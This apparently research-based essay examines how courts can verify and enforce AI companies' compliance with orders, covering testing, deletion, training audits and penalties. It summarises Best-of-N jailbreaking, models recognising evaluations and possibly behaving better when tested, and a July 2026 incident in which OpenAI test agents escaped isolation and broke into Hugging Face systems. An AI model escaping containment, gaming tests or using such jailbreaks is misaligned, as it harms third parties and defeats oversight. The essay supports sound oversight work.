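Clearview AI, a New York company, collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service that it sells mainly to police. European data protection regulators have ordered it to stop processing photographs of their countries' residents. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France fined it another €5.2 million the next year because it had sent no proof that it was complying, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties came from regulators, so they are not direct evidence of how Clearview responds to court orders.

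Clearview has not paid these fines. It says it has no office or customers in the European Union and that European privacy law does not apply to it, and it called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". That has been true so far, because American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments and the company has little in Europe that a regulator could seize. The French regulator had threatened Clearview with €100,000 for each day of delay, the same rate the Amsterdam judge later set for xAI. The threat is more serious for X, which has an Irish company with European users and advertisers.

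Clearview has behaved differently in the United States. In 2022 it settled an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide. It had a lot to lose at home, and the settlement let it keep selling to police outside Illinois. Deleting all Europeans from the database would have cost far more, and Clearview says it cannot tell from a photograph where someone lives.

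### Sorting the orders by cost

| Order | What obeying costs | Response | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an alleged stalker's account locked | Almost nothing | OpenAI had already locked it | OpenAI's own records |
| Drop "Cameo" | A new name | OpenAI renamed the feature | Visible to every user |
| Drop "io" | A new name before launch | OpenAI appealed, reposted the announcement, then dropped the name | Visible, though IYO alleged a breach |
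| Keep lyric filters on Claude | Upkeep of existing filters | Anthropic agreed | The publishers can test Claude |
| Pay for pirated books and destroy the copies | $1.5 billion, well below the risk at trial | Anthropic settled | Payments are easy to check, destruction is not |
| Keep and hand over chat logs | Users' trust, and perhaps the case | OpenAI preserved the logs and fought the handover | Disputed, with a request for sanctions |
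| Stop Grok undressing people | A popular feature, or constant policing of it | xAI fought the case after tightening its filters | Fewer such images, but no test on Dutch residents |
| Stop using agents built on Capconvert's data | Possibly the whole business | The agents kept working | The judge found a violation |
| Regulators' orders to Clearview | European faces in its database, plus about €96 million | Clearview refused | The fines remain unpaid |

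AI companies' responses have roughly followed the cost of obeying compared with the cost of refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted or soon carried out the orders that cost little to obey, and the open disputes are over the expensive ones. Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement also fits this pattern, because the company was otherwise risking a verdict that could have ruined it.

Several companies had also changed their conduct before a judge ordered them to. OpenAI had locked the account, Anthropic had built its filters, and xAI had tightened Grok's restrictions. The court orders then made these changes harder to reverse. That is useful, but it means the orders were not the only cause of the good behaviour that followed.

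The effect of cost is also hard to separate from other factors. The orders that were cheapest to obey were also the clearest, and a breach of a trademark ban is usually visible on a screen. The expensive orders concerned conduct hidden inside a company's systems. So companies may obey cheap orders because they are cheap, or because they would be caught if they didn't. Clearview may also have refused to comply because regulators could not reach its money.

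Nine cases are far too few to separate these explanations. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic fully obeyed all four of the least burdensome orders, a true compliance rate of only 47% would produce four out of four about one time in twenty. Four of the nine cases involve OpenAI, and most of the American ones come from the same federal district in California. All nine are also cases that journalists or law firms thought worth describing. Quiet compliance attracts little coverage, which would make the record look worse than it is, while undiscovered breaches would make it look better.

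The sample also provides almost no evidence about compliance with the orders that would hurt a leading developer most. No court in these cases ordered OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to withdraw its main model or retrain it without the disputed material. The Munich order against OpenAI comes closest, since the court held that the model contained the lyrics, but it concerns only nine songs.

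## How can a court tell whether an AI company has complied?

AI companies have fought hardest over orders about what happens inside their own systems, which the other side cannot inspect. Judges face a similar problem with government agencies. Parrillo found that when an agency fails to do what a court ordered, the judge's main difficulty is learning why and whether the agency could do more.

He drew on about 1,400 lawsuits, from roughly 1990 to 2015, in which someone asked a judge to hold a federal agency in contempt and the judge did not do so. His assistants picked out the cases in which the agency or the judge had taken the threat of contempt seriously, and he read the filings from about 200 of them.

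### What judges usually have to go on

Judges in these cases seldom questioned officials in court. They relied on status reports and on sworn written statements that no opposing lawyer had tested. In one California case, the Fish and Wildlife Service had to mark out protected habitat for five rare plants. It wanted twelve months and the plaintiffs wanted four, so the judge gave it eight. A week before the deadline, the agency asked for eight more months. The plaintiffs offered three and asked the judge to hold the agency in contempt. The agency finished within those three months.

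An official swore that the agency had sped up by taking staff off other rules, some of which also had court deadlines. That may well have been true, but the judge never learned how much of the original delay had been necessary or how losing those staff affected the other rules.

Parrillo describes judges settling for a target that is not obviously wrong, such as the agency's own proposal, its past pace of work, or the midpoint between the two sides. But an agency that has always been slow can meet a target based on its past pace without trying harder.

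In the 1980s, a former official helped a judge test EPA's claim that it needed four years to write rules on nitrogen oxides. The plaintiffs found David Hawkins, who had held the post directly above that of EPA's witness under the previous president. He listed rules of similar difficulty that had taken far less time, and the judge allowed two years. EPA met the deadline, but another court found the rule badly reasoned, and EPA took fifteen more years to fix it. Parrillo found no other former official who had testified in this way. AI companies often lose engineers to rivals and start-ups, so a plaintiff in an AI case might find such a witness more easily, if confidentiality agreements allow it.

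A judge can see more of how a company made a decision than of how a federal agency did, because the government can often withhold officials' deliberations, while a company can generally withhold only its dealings with its lawyers. That is how Apple's internal debate about its commission became public.

### Does watching make a difference?

Costa Rica's Supreme Court has a constitutional chamber, the Sala IV, that hears large numbers of everyday complaints about public services. In March 2007 it ordered the culture ministry to make its museums accessible after Eduardo Vargas, who uses a wheelchair, sued. Almost four years later, the museums still lacked the ramps he needed, and he had given up. The Tico Times' *Sala IV rulings not being enforced* (2011) reported that officials carried out 931 of 2,355 rulings, or 39.5%, between October 2009 and October 2010. The newspaper's figures for the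 education ministry, supposedly the worst offender, do not fit within those totals, so its breakdown is unreliable.

The chamber collected these figures with help from a research programme called State of the Nation. Varun Gauri, Jeffrey Staton and Jorge Vargas Cullell, the programme's deputy director, used the chamber's records to test whether monitoring affected compliance. The chamber had announced at a press conference that it was tracking compliance. Their paper, *A Public Strategy for Compliance Monitoring*, compares orders the chamber issued just before the announcement with those it issued just after. Officials carried out the later orders about two months sooner.

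This is unusually good evidence, because the two groups of orders should have been much alike apart from the date. If the announcement also made officials hurry with older orders, the true effect was larger than the comparison shows. The cases were also routine and hardly anyone was following them, which is encouraging for people with small claims against a company's algorithm. But a comparison around one date cannot show whether officials stayed quicker once the news had faded. The chamber's president told The Tico Times that the chamber still relied on citizens to report what had happened in their cases, but many citizens, like Vargas, stop asking.

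Colombia's Constitutional Court checked compliance in public. In January 2004, in decision T-025, it ruled that the state was failing people displaced by armed conflict. It ordered the government to produce a plan and a budget by fixed dates, and it kept the case open. Over the next seven years it held 21 public hearings and issued nearly 100 follow-up decisions. Activists, church groups and academics formed a commission that surveyed displaced people, and the court used the commission's data and adopted 20 indicators of progress. An official in the ombudsman's office recalled agencies hurrying because they were about to go before the court.

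César Rodríguez-Garavito, a Colombian legal scholar, compared T-025 with two other rulings by the same court. In 1998 the court issued detailed orders about overcrowded prisons and left the monitoring to other bodies. He rated the impact as low, and in 2013 the court had to rule on overcrowding again. In 2008 it ordered reform of the health system and planned close monitoring, but then held no hearings, and he rated the impact as moderate. He rated the impact of T-025 as high. The budget for displaced people was more than ten times larger in 2010 than in 2003, and nearly 80% of displaced people had access to schooling and health care.

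Of the displaced people, 98% still lived in poverty and only 5.5% had adequate housing. He defined impact broadly, including changes in how newspapers described the problem. He had three cases, one less than three years old, so he could not rule out that displaced people simply had more allies.

Cruz Rodríguez (2019), in *Decisiones estructurales y seguimiento judicial en Colombia (1997-2017)*, took a wider sample, starting from fourteen such rulings over twenty years. He also found implementation more likely when the court monitored intensively. He warns that long supervision can make an emergency seem normal, give one court too much of the work, and take control of a dispute away from the people it harms. According to ESCR-Net, a human rights network, the court was still issuing follow-up orders in 2020.

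Both courts made it easier for outsiders to notice disobedience. The political scientist Georg Vanberg built a theory of constitutional courts around how visible disobedience is. Judges control neither money nor police, so a government that dislikes a ruling can evade it. It loses votes for doing so only if the public respects the court and can see what the government is doing. Because judges know this, Vanberg expects them to rule more cautiously when evasion would go unnoticed. He tested the theory on Germany's constitutional court with statistics on its decisions, case studies and interviews with judges and legislators. *Pushing boundaries* summarises his finding that the court did hold back when the public was unlikely to notice non-compliance. This finding concerns judges' behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about the governments that have to obey them.

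Visibility helps a court only when the public is on its side, as two examples in Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* show. In 1992 the German court struck down a fixed subsidy to political parties. Parliament replaced it with a bonus for each party's first five million votes, which had much the same effect and which few voters would have noticed. In 1995 the court ruled that Bavaria could not require a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. Everyone could see the crosses, but more than 700,000 people signed a petition against the ruling, and Bavaria's new law still put a cross in every classroom and told principals to look for a compromise if parents objected. Sternberg, who also studies public support for courts, doubts that every court has enough of it.

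A change to a chatbot's filter is more like the party subsidy than the crucifix, because few users would notice a weaker filter and those who did might be pleased. If a court wants public pressure to influence an AI company, somebody has to measure compliance and publish the result.

### Testing what a model produces

An order about outputs, such as a ban on printing song lyrics or undressing people in photographs, is the easiest kind to test from outside. Suppose a model breaks the order in a fraction *p* of its answers and a tester tries *n* separate prompts. The chance of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the tester sees none, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, because at any higher rate the test would have found at least one violation more than 95% of the time.

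If an AI system violates an order on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent tests all find no violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small. A tester who tries 300 prompts and finds no violations can say only that the violation rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no violations, or about 47,000 if one test finds a violation.

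Even a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day could break the order 100 times daily. Showing with 95% confidence that it averages no more than one violation a day would take about three million tests without a violation.

By the same formula, a small test tends to make the company look more compliant than it is. If the true violation rate is 1 in 10,000, someone who tries 1,000 prompts will find no violations about 90% of the time. A thousand clean answers are therefore very weak evidence of compliance, even though one violation can prove a breach of a strict ban. This is why xAI's own clean retest of Grok in the Amsterdam case proved so little.

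The choice of prompts matters even more than their number. Suppose one request in 10,000 involves song lyrics. A random sample of 30,000 requests would contain about three of them, and a model with almost no filter could pass the test. The tester should use only requests that could lead to a violation, and the court order should specify whether the violation rate it limits is a share of those requests or of all requests.

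Testing with ordinary requests also understates what a determined person can get. If a model refuses a forbidden request 99% of the time and its answers vary independently, someone who repeats the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through, and 300 tries raise it to 95%. Hughes and colleagues, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), automated a similar approach, trying up to 10,000 variations of each prompt with changes such as shuffled letters and random capitals. They got past GPT-4o's safeguards for 89% of the harmful requests. A court concerned about stalkers and deepfake forums should therefore order tests that imitate them. The company can fairly reply that no system survives unlimited attempts, so the order should also specify how much effort the safeguards must withstand.

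Another model will usually judge the 30,000 answers. If the judging model misses a fifth of the violations, the true upper bound on the violation rate is a quarter higher than the formula gives. A test that finds no violations applies only until the company changes the model or its filter.

A harder problem is that the model may recognise the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. Researchers exposed the gap by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model may do something similar without anybody programming it to, because test prompts often look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real conversations. When a test was paired with a real conversation, the best model, Gemini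 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If a model behaved better when it suspected a test, the 3/*n* bound would be meaningless, because the test answers would not represent the answers the public gets.

Testers can make their tests harder to recognize by using ordinary accounts, unannounced dates and prompts copied from real users. A better check is to read a sample of the model's responses to real users. A court can order a company to hand these over, as one did with ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* case.

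A judge could specify in the order the kinds of prompt to test, the number of tests and the highest failure rate allowed. The company would then know what it had to do, and the two sides would have less to argue about afterwards.

### Proving that something has gone

Orders to delete are harder to check than orders about outputs, because the court has to confirm that no copies remain. A dataset of pirated books may survive in backups, on a contractor's server, on a researcher's laptop, or in the cleaned-up form that engineers prepare for training. If the order also covers models, the company has to trace the models derived from them, including fine-tuned versions, smaller models trained to imitate them, and later models trained on their answers. If the company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), thousands of people outside the company may have copies.

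Regulators usually rely on a sworn certificate of compliance. When the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models in 2021, the company had to confirm the deletion in a statement under penalty of perjury. The person who signs such a statement has a strong reason to ask colleagues whether it is true. But certificates can be unreliable. Cambridge Analytica and the researcher who had supplied it with Facebook users' data both certified to Facebook that the data had been destroyed. In March 2018, Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed, which came from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

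An expert with access to Anthropic's servers could search them for pirated books by hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Library Genesis, one of the pirate libraries that Anthropic used, already indexes its books by their hashes, so the expert could find matching files without opening any others. A hash changes completely if a single character in the file changes, so the search would miss any book that engineers had converted to plain text, the form used in training. The expert would also have to search for distinctive sentences from the books.

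Retraining a model from scratch without the disputed files would remove what it learned from them, but this is very expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods known as machine unlearning. Most of them train the finished model a little more so that it stops producing the unwanted material, but the material often remains in the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested methods designed to remove material while keeping the model useful. The models kept on average 21% of what they were supposed to have lost. When their weights were stored less precisely, a routine step that companies take to save money, the figure rose to 83%.

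Lee and colleagues had more success in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a fresh model to copy the answers of one that had been through unlearning, and the hidden knowledge mostly did not carry over. On their test tasks, a version of this method resisted recovery of that knowledge as well as retraining did, using 60% to 80% of the computing power retraining needs. That saving is too small for a developer to consider the method a cheap alternative.

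A court could also ask an expert to try to extract the material from the model. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 about 70%, without the researchers bypassing their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost 96% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and stopped after about 4%.

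GPT-4.1's result is the difficult one for a judge to interpret, because the model may have memorised little of the book, or it may have memorised all of it and had a better filter. An outsider who can only type prompts cannot tell which. If an expert extracts the text from a model without internet access, that is close to proof that the model still contains it, but a failed attempt shows only that this expert could not extract it. If a court ordered OpenAI to remove the nine songs from its models, rather than just stop ChatGPT printing them, the expert would need to test the models with their filters switched off.

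### Looking into training

Some orders would govern how a company trains its models, for example by banning the use of certain data. The public cannot see training, so the evidence has to come from the company's records.

Records of computing power show which chips ran, for how long and for which project. They are good for detecting a large secret training run, because training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves electricity bills. A cloud company may hold a second set of records that the developer cannot edit. Neither set shows what the training data contained, and both are nearly useless for detecting small breaches, because fine-tuning a model on a few hundred songs could take a handful of chips an afternoon.

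Data logs list the sources used in each training run. If the company kept the data itself, an expert can search it. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released OLMoTrace, which matches a model's answer to passages in its training data within seconds, even though that data contains trillions of words and word fragments. Since such a tool exists, a company that says it cannot search its training data for nine songs should have to explain why.

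The third kind of record is the checkpoint, a copy of the model that engineers save at intervals during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how to use checkpoints to test whether the data logs are accurate. The company records fingerprints of its data and checkpoints during training, so that it cannot rewrite them later. An inspector then picks a stretch of training, repeats it with the data listed in the logs, and checks whether the resulting model is close to the next checkpoint, which it should not be if the company used other data.

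Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the inspector has to sample. If a company falsified 10 of 1,000 stretches, an inspector who repeated 100 at random would have about a 65% chance of choosing at least one of the ten, using roughly a tenth of the original computing power. Even if the inspector repeats a falsified stretch, a few extra pages added to it might change the model too little to detect, because repeated runs on these chips rarely match exactly.

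When training records are unavailable, researchers have tried to infer from the finished model whether it was trained on a particular text, but this works poorly. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested one of the most powerful methods. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method picked the right one less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is too low to justify holding anyone in contempt.

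Even good records can leave some things hidden. A company could train on another model's answers, which may pass on a book's contents even if the book itself never appears in the data. It could also use a contractor or a foreign affiliate whose logs the court never sees. None of these methods works for training that happened before anyone kept records, so an early preservation order is valuable.

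In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the law professor Caputo (2026) proposes that US government agencies, which reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, keep records like these continuously. Each system would have a dossier that sets out its purpose, how the agency evaluates and monitors it, and which versions the agency has run. A large enough change to the model would require a new public process, and judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. His proposal concerns agencies, but a judge could order a company to keep the same kind of file. A company without those records would then be violating the order, even if no one could prove what it had done with the data.

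### Who should check

| Who checks | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything | It gains from a clean result |
| The plaintiff | The public product, and whatever the judge makes the company hand over | It gains from finding a breach, and may run out of money |
| An expert whom the judge appoints | Whatever the order opens up | Hard to find someone skilled with no ties to the industry |
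| An outside evaluator whom the company hires | Whatever the contract allows | It may want the company's next contract |

The company has to do most of the routine testing, because nobody else can check every new version before release. Its results are more credible if it must keep the raw data and someone else can repeat a random sample of the tests. Paying an outside assessor is not enough to make the results credible, as the favourable reports from Facebook's privacy assessors showed.

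Plaintiffs such as GEMA are best placed to check a model's outputs, but they are much less able to check deletion and training. For those, a judge needs an expert with access to the company's systems. US federal judges can appoint one under the Federal Rules of Evidence and make the parties pay. For an order that lasts years, they could appoint a technical committee, as in the Microsoft antitrust case.

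Outside investigators can help establish what happened if they can see a company's records, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and reached the internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The first account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test, but Perez notes that later reports by OpenAI and by investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, replaced it. He wants the law to guarantee supervising authorities and independent evaluators access to such evidence, so that they do not depend on a company's goodwill.

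### Trade secrets

Companies will object that inspection exposes trade secrets. This is a good reason to limit who sees the evidence, but a weak reason to refuse inspection. Rivals would gain a great deal from knowing a developer's choice of training data, and a published description of a filter would help people get around it. But US courts have never treated trade secrets as absolutely protected from disclosure in a lawsuit. Judges routinely restrict sensitive material to outside lawyers and named experts, and experts read software companies' source code on locked-down computers.

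Outside experts have already inspected AI training data in litigation. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its data on two dedicated virtual machines. In November 2024, the publishers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results stored on one of them. The publishers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders, so the publishers could not use it to show where their articles had gone. The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a system change that they had requested. Either way, the inspectors lost work because OpenAI ran the machines. An independent expert should control the workspace and keep a copy of the results elsewhere.

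An expert can also answer the court's question without revealing the company's secrets. To check whether the company has obeyed a ban on using certain books, the expert needs to report only whether the books are in the data, and the plaintiff never has to see the rest of the data. But the plaintiff has to trust a search it cannot repeat, so its own expert should at least see the method and be able to suggest search terms. The judge can bar both experts from working for the company's competitors for a year or two. The court can also publish the failure rates and the list of missed deadlines. These would give rivals nothing to copy, but customers and journalists could understand them.

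## Which penalties and remedies change a company's behaviour?

Inspection deters a company only if the company stands to lose something from a breach. A company that cares only about money will disobey a court when the gain from disobeying is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Before the company pays, somebody has to discover the breach, convince a judge and collect the money. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the company pays only about half the time, and the penalty has to be about twice the gain before obeying becomes cheaper. If collection always fails, the size of the penalty makes no difference. Clearview, for example, has little in Europe for regulators to seize, however much they fine it.

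### The sum behind the Amsterdam penalty

The judge in the Grok case attached a penalty because the companies had flatly denied a problem that the evidence suggested was real. The judge reasoned that they would owe nothing if their safeguards worked as well as they claimed. At the Amsterdam District Court's rate of €100,000 a day, xAI would reach its €10 million cap after 100 days. The ban would remain in force, but xAI would owe nothing more for further breaches unless Offlimits went back to court for a new penalty.

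If ignoring the ban earned xAI €60,000 a day (an invented figure) and xAI were certain to have to pay the €100,000 daily penalty, it would lose €40,000 a day until the penalty reached its €10 million cap after 100 days. It would then keep the full €60,000 a day and recover its €4 million loss by day 167. Over a year, it would earn €21.9 million and pay €10 million. If it had only a 50% chance of having to pay, the expected penalty would be €50,000 a day, and ignoring the ban would be profitable on average from the first day.

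If X's American and Irish companies also had to pay their maximum penalties, the group would need 500 days at €60,000 a day to cover the total.

The table shows what one company would owe under this penalty and three alternatives. The last row assumes the company takes in €20 billion a year. It uses the highest daily rate the European Commission can charge a very large platform under the EU's Digital Services Act, which is 5% of average daily worldwide turnover. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X under that Act in January 2026.

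| Penalty | Owed after 100 days | Owed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| €100,000 a day, no cap | €10 million | €36.5 million |
| €100,000 a day, rising by €100,000 every 30 days, no cap | €22 million | about €240 million |
| 5% of daily turnover | about €274 million | €1 billion |

Removing the cap is enough to deter the company that gains €60,000 a day. A company that gains €150,000 a day would still disobey, because its gain would exceed the penalty every day. The rising penalty would catch up with that company's gains on day 60 and cost it more each month after that. A penalty that keeps rising eventually exceeds any steady gain, although the company could still profit from a short breach.

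A turnover-based penalty costs a large company far more, but it depends on the company's sales rather than what it gains from the breach. A developer that has raised billions from investors but sold very little would barely be affected. For a very large company with one minor offending feature, the same percentage might be so harsh that a judge would refuse to impose it.

The Dutch competition authority ordered Apple to let dating apps take payments outside Apple's own system or pay €5 million a week, up to €50 million. The weekly penalty was less than a tenth of 1% of Apple's weekly revenue, and Apple incurred the full €50 million between January and March 2022. The authority warned that it might impose a second, higher penalty, and in June it accepted Apple's revised terms. The threat of a new penalty probably influenced Apple more than the last few weeks of the old one, but Apple was also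 negotiating throughout.

### Who has to act

The penalty sum leaves out something that matters as much as the amount, which is whose cooperation the court needs.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Usual weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Damages or a settlement | The company, or officers who seize its assets | The company may treat the payment as a cost of business |
| Daily penalty | An opponent who proves the breach and collects | A cap, or a rate below the gain |
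| Sum for each violation | Somebody who counts the violations | Hidden violations |
| Deletion order | The company's own engineers | Copies that outsiders cannot see |
| Ban on use | The company, with the public able to watch | Lawful users lose the product too |
| Personal liability | A named executive | The executive may be out of reach |
| Pressure on intermediaries | App stores, banks, networks | Workarounds, and harm to users |

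Under the Amsterdam order, xAI owes the same €100,000 whether Grok undresses one person or ten thousand on a given day. Once xAI has broken the order that day, the penalty gives it no financial reason to limit the damage. A penalty for each violation would. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown. The FTC enforces the Act and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation, so a platform that ignored a thousand requests could owe over $50 million. Because each victim files a request, the FTC can use the requests to count violations.

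The same method can put pressure on intermediaries. A US law banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and set penalties for app stores and hosting companies of $5,000 for each American user they helped to reach the app. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the penalties could have come to as much as $850 billion. Apple and Google removed the app as the law took effect in January 2025, then restored it in February after the attorney general assured them that they would not be penalised. They had little reason to risk such sums for another company's app, but the pressure lasted only as long as the government was willing to enforce the law.

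Courts can penalise executives personally as well as fining the company. An employer can reimburse an executive's fine but can't take on their prison sentence. The threat of prison is strongest when the executive lives in the court's country and can carry out the order. Jailing a local lawyer who has no control over the company's servers may change nothing on those servers.

### Deleting the model

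One of the FTC's two best-known deletion orders was against Everalbum, which had trained face-recognition models on photographs from its storage app without proper consent. The May 2021 order gave the company 90 days to delete the face data it had extracted without express consent, along with "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from its users' biometric information.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and its system wrongly flagged customers. Under an agreed court order of February 2024, it had 45 days to delete the photographs, the videos and every model derived from them. The order also banned it from using facial recognition in its shops or online for five years. As with Everalbum, the only proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement, Perez notes.

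A ban on use is a sensible addition because it covers any copy that nobody found. A hidden model is worth much less to a company that cannot use it openly, though the company could still learn from it in private or sell it.

Neither order applied to a company that badly wanted to keep its model. Everalbum had already closed the app and said its newer software used none of the users' photographs. Rite Aid had stopped using its system in 2020 and was in bankruptcy when it settled. A leading AI developer would lose far more by destroying its main model, so it would have far more reason to fight such an order.

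### Do large payments change what companies do next?

The evidence is thin, and the best-known example is discouraging. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken an FTC privacy order, and within four years the FTC accused it of breaking the new order too. The accusation doesn't prove a violation, and the company might have behaved worse without the payment. New York City's large payouts to injured prisoners did not make its jails safer either, although taxpayers paid for them rather than the jails' managers.

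Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is hard to interpret as a test of whether payments change a company's behaviour. It was less than a month of the company's revenue at its early 2026 rate. It covered the pirated library and not training, so it gave Anthropic a reason to buy books rather than to stop training on them. Other developers might also start buying books because of the settlement, but outsiders would find that change hard to see.

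A payment for past conduct changes a company's future behaviour only if the company expects to pay again. A daily penalty creates that expectation directly, because the company owes more for each day it fails to comply. After a settlement, somebody has to find the next violation and bring a new case, which may take years.

### X in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Court used most of the remedies in the table against one company, X, within two months. On 7 August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who was leading inquiries into online threats to Brazil's democracy, gave X two hours to block nine people's accounts or pay R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that accounts in the case had harassed a federal police officer and published photographs of him and his family, including a child.

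According to the vote Moraes (2024) put to his colleagues, Google and Meta met their deadlines for the equivalent orders, but X did not block the accounts. A court official tried to find the company's legal representative, learned that someone else now had the job, and could not reach her. On 16 August Moraes gave X another 24 hours to comply, after which its administrator, Rachel de Oliveira Villa Nova Conceição, would personally owe R$20,000 a day and could face arrest. The next day X announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations to protect its staff, while keeping the service available to Brazilians.

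The threat to jail a local executive had therefore left the court without the one person it could reach. Moraes then froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls, and made it jointly liable for X's fines. Some legal experts questioned his argument that the two companies formed a single group, according to ABC News' *Brazil judge makes new requests to allow X to be reinstated*. X still ignored a deadline to name a new representative. Moraes wrote that the fines, the joint liability and the summonses had proved "totally useless".

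On 30 August he suspended X throughout Brazil until it obeyed his orders, paid its fines and appointed a representative. He told the telecoms regulator, Anatel, to carry out the block, and internet providers cut off access. He also ordered Apple and Google to remove X and VPN apps, which can disguise a user's location, from their app stores. He put this order on hold the same day to spare other companies needless disruption, but kept a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. A panel of the court upheld the suspension of X on 2 September.

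Banks helped to enforce the fines. JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reports that Moraes had R$18.35 million moved from X's and Starlink's frozen accounts to the national treasury. X then briefly got round the block when an app update sent users through the servers of Cloudflare and similar companies. *Top court justice orders X to end new blockade circumvention* (Almeida, 2024) reports that Anatel traced the route with help from telecoms providers and Cloudflare. On 18 September Moraes threatened a fine of R$5 million a day, a hundred times the original rate. X attributed its return to a change of servers.

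Two days later X made Conceição its legal representative again. It blocked the accounts and paid R$28.6 million (about $5.1 million) in fines, according to Brazil Reports' *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines* (2024). Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, 39 days after he imposed it.

Fines of R$50,000 a day failed for weeks to make X comply, and several later pressures that came at once could explain why it eventually did. ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension* quotes an analyst who thought X could not afford to lose its third-largest market, which had 22 million users before the block, according to Fortune (2024). Brazilian media credited the pressure on Starlink. The much larger fine may also have helped. We can't tell from X's case which explanation is right, but in each of them the court affected something Musk valued more than the money he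 was losing to the daily fines.

Musk's conduct also shows the limits of comparing a penalty with the financial gain from disobeying, because an owner who values the fight itself gains more than money. According to press reports that Moraes quoted, Musk had said in April that he would restore blocked accounts even if it closed X in Brazil and hurt its profits. Brazil's prosecutor-general cited another report that Musk had complied with hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey without complaint.

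An AI service that runs on servers its developer controls could be treated the same way. Internet providers could block it, app stores could remove it, and cloud companies could stop renting chips to the developer. But if a model's weights are public, people can run copies on their own computers, and those copies would keep working even if the developer's website were blocked.

### Anthropic and the directive of 12 June 2026

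X took six weeks to name a representative after Moraes's first order. Anthropic obeyed the US Commerce Department's directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, while saying publicly that the department was wrong.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and barred even its own foreign employees from the two models. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic withdrew both models that day and left its others running.

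Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had described one narrow way around the safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It argued that such a finding should not force the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying that standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

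The exact penalty for refusing the directive is unknown because its legal basis has not been published. If the usual export control statute applied, each wilful violation could have brought a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for the individuals responsible, and each foreign user might have counted as a separate violation. By obeying, Anthropic risked losing 19 days of income from two models, a loss almost any company would accept to avoid such penalties.

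Penalties are probably not the whole explanation. Perez describes how OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request and under protest, though the request rested only on voluntary agreements. AI companies depend on the federal government for contracts, and for goodwill that a single judge cannot give or take away, so the directive is a poor guide to how they would respond to a court. The directive also shows that a leading developer can withdraw a model from everyone on the day it is told to.

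### Why judges hold back

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a range of outcomes open to American courts in copyright cases, from no liability to shutting generative AI down completely. The harshest outcomes are plausible because US copyright law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies, but judges have good reasons to avoid them.

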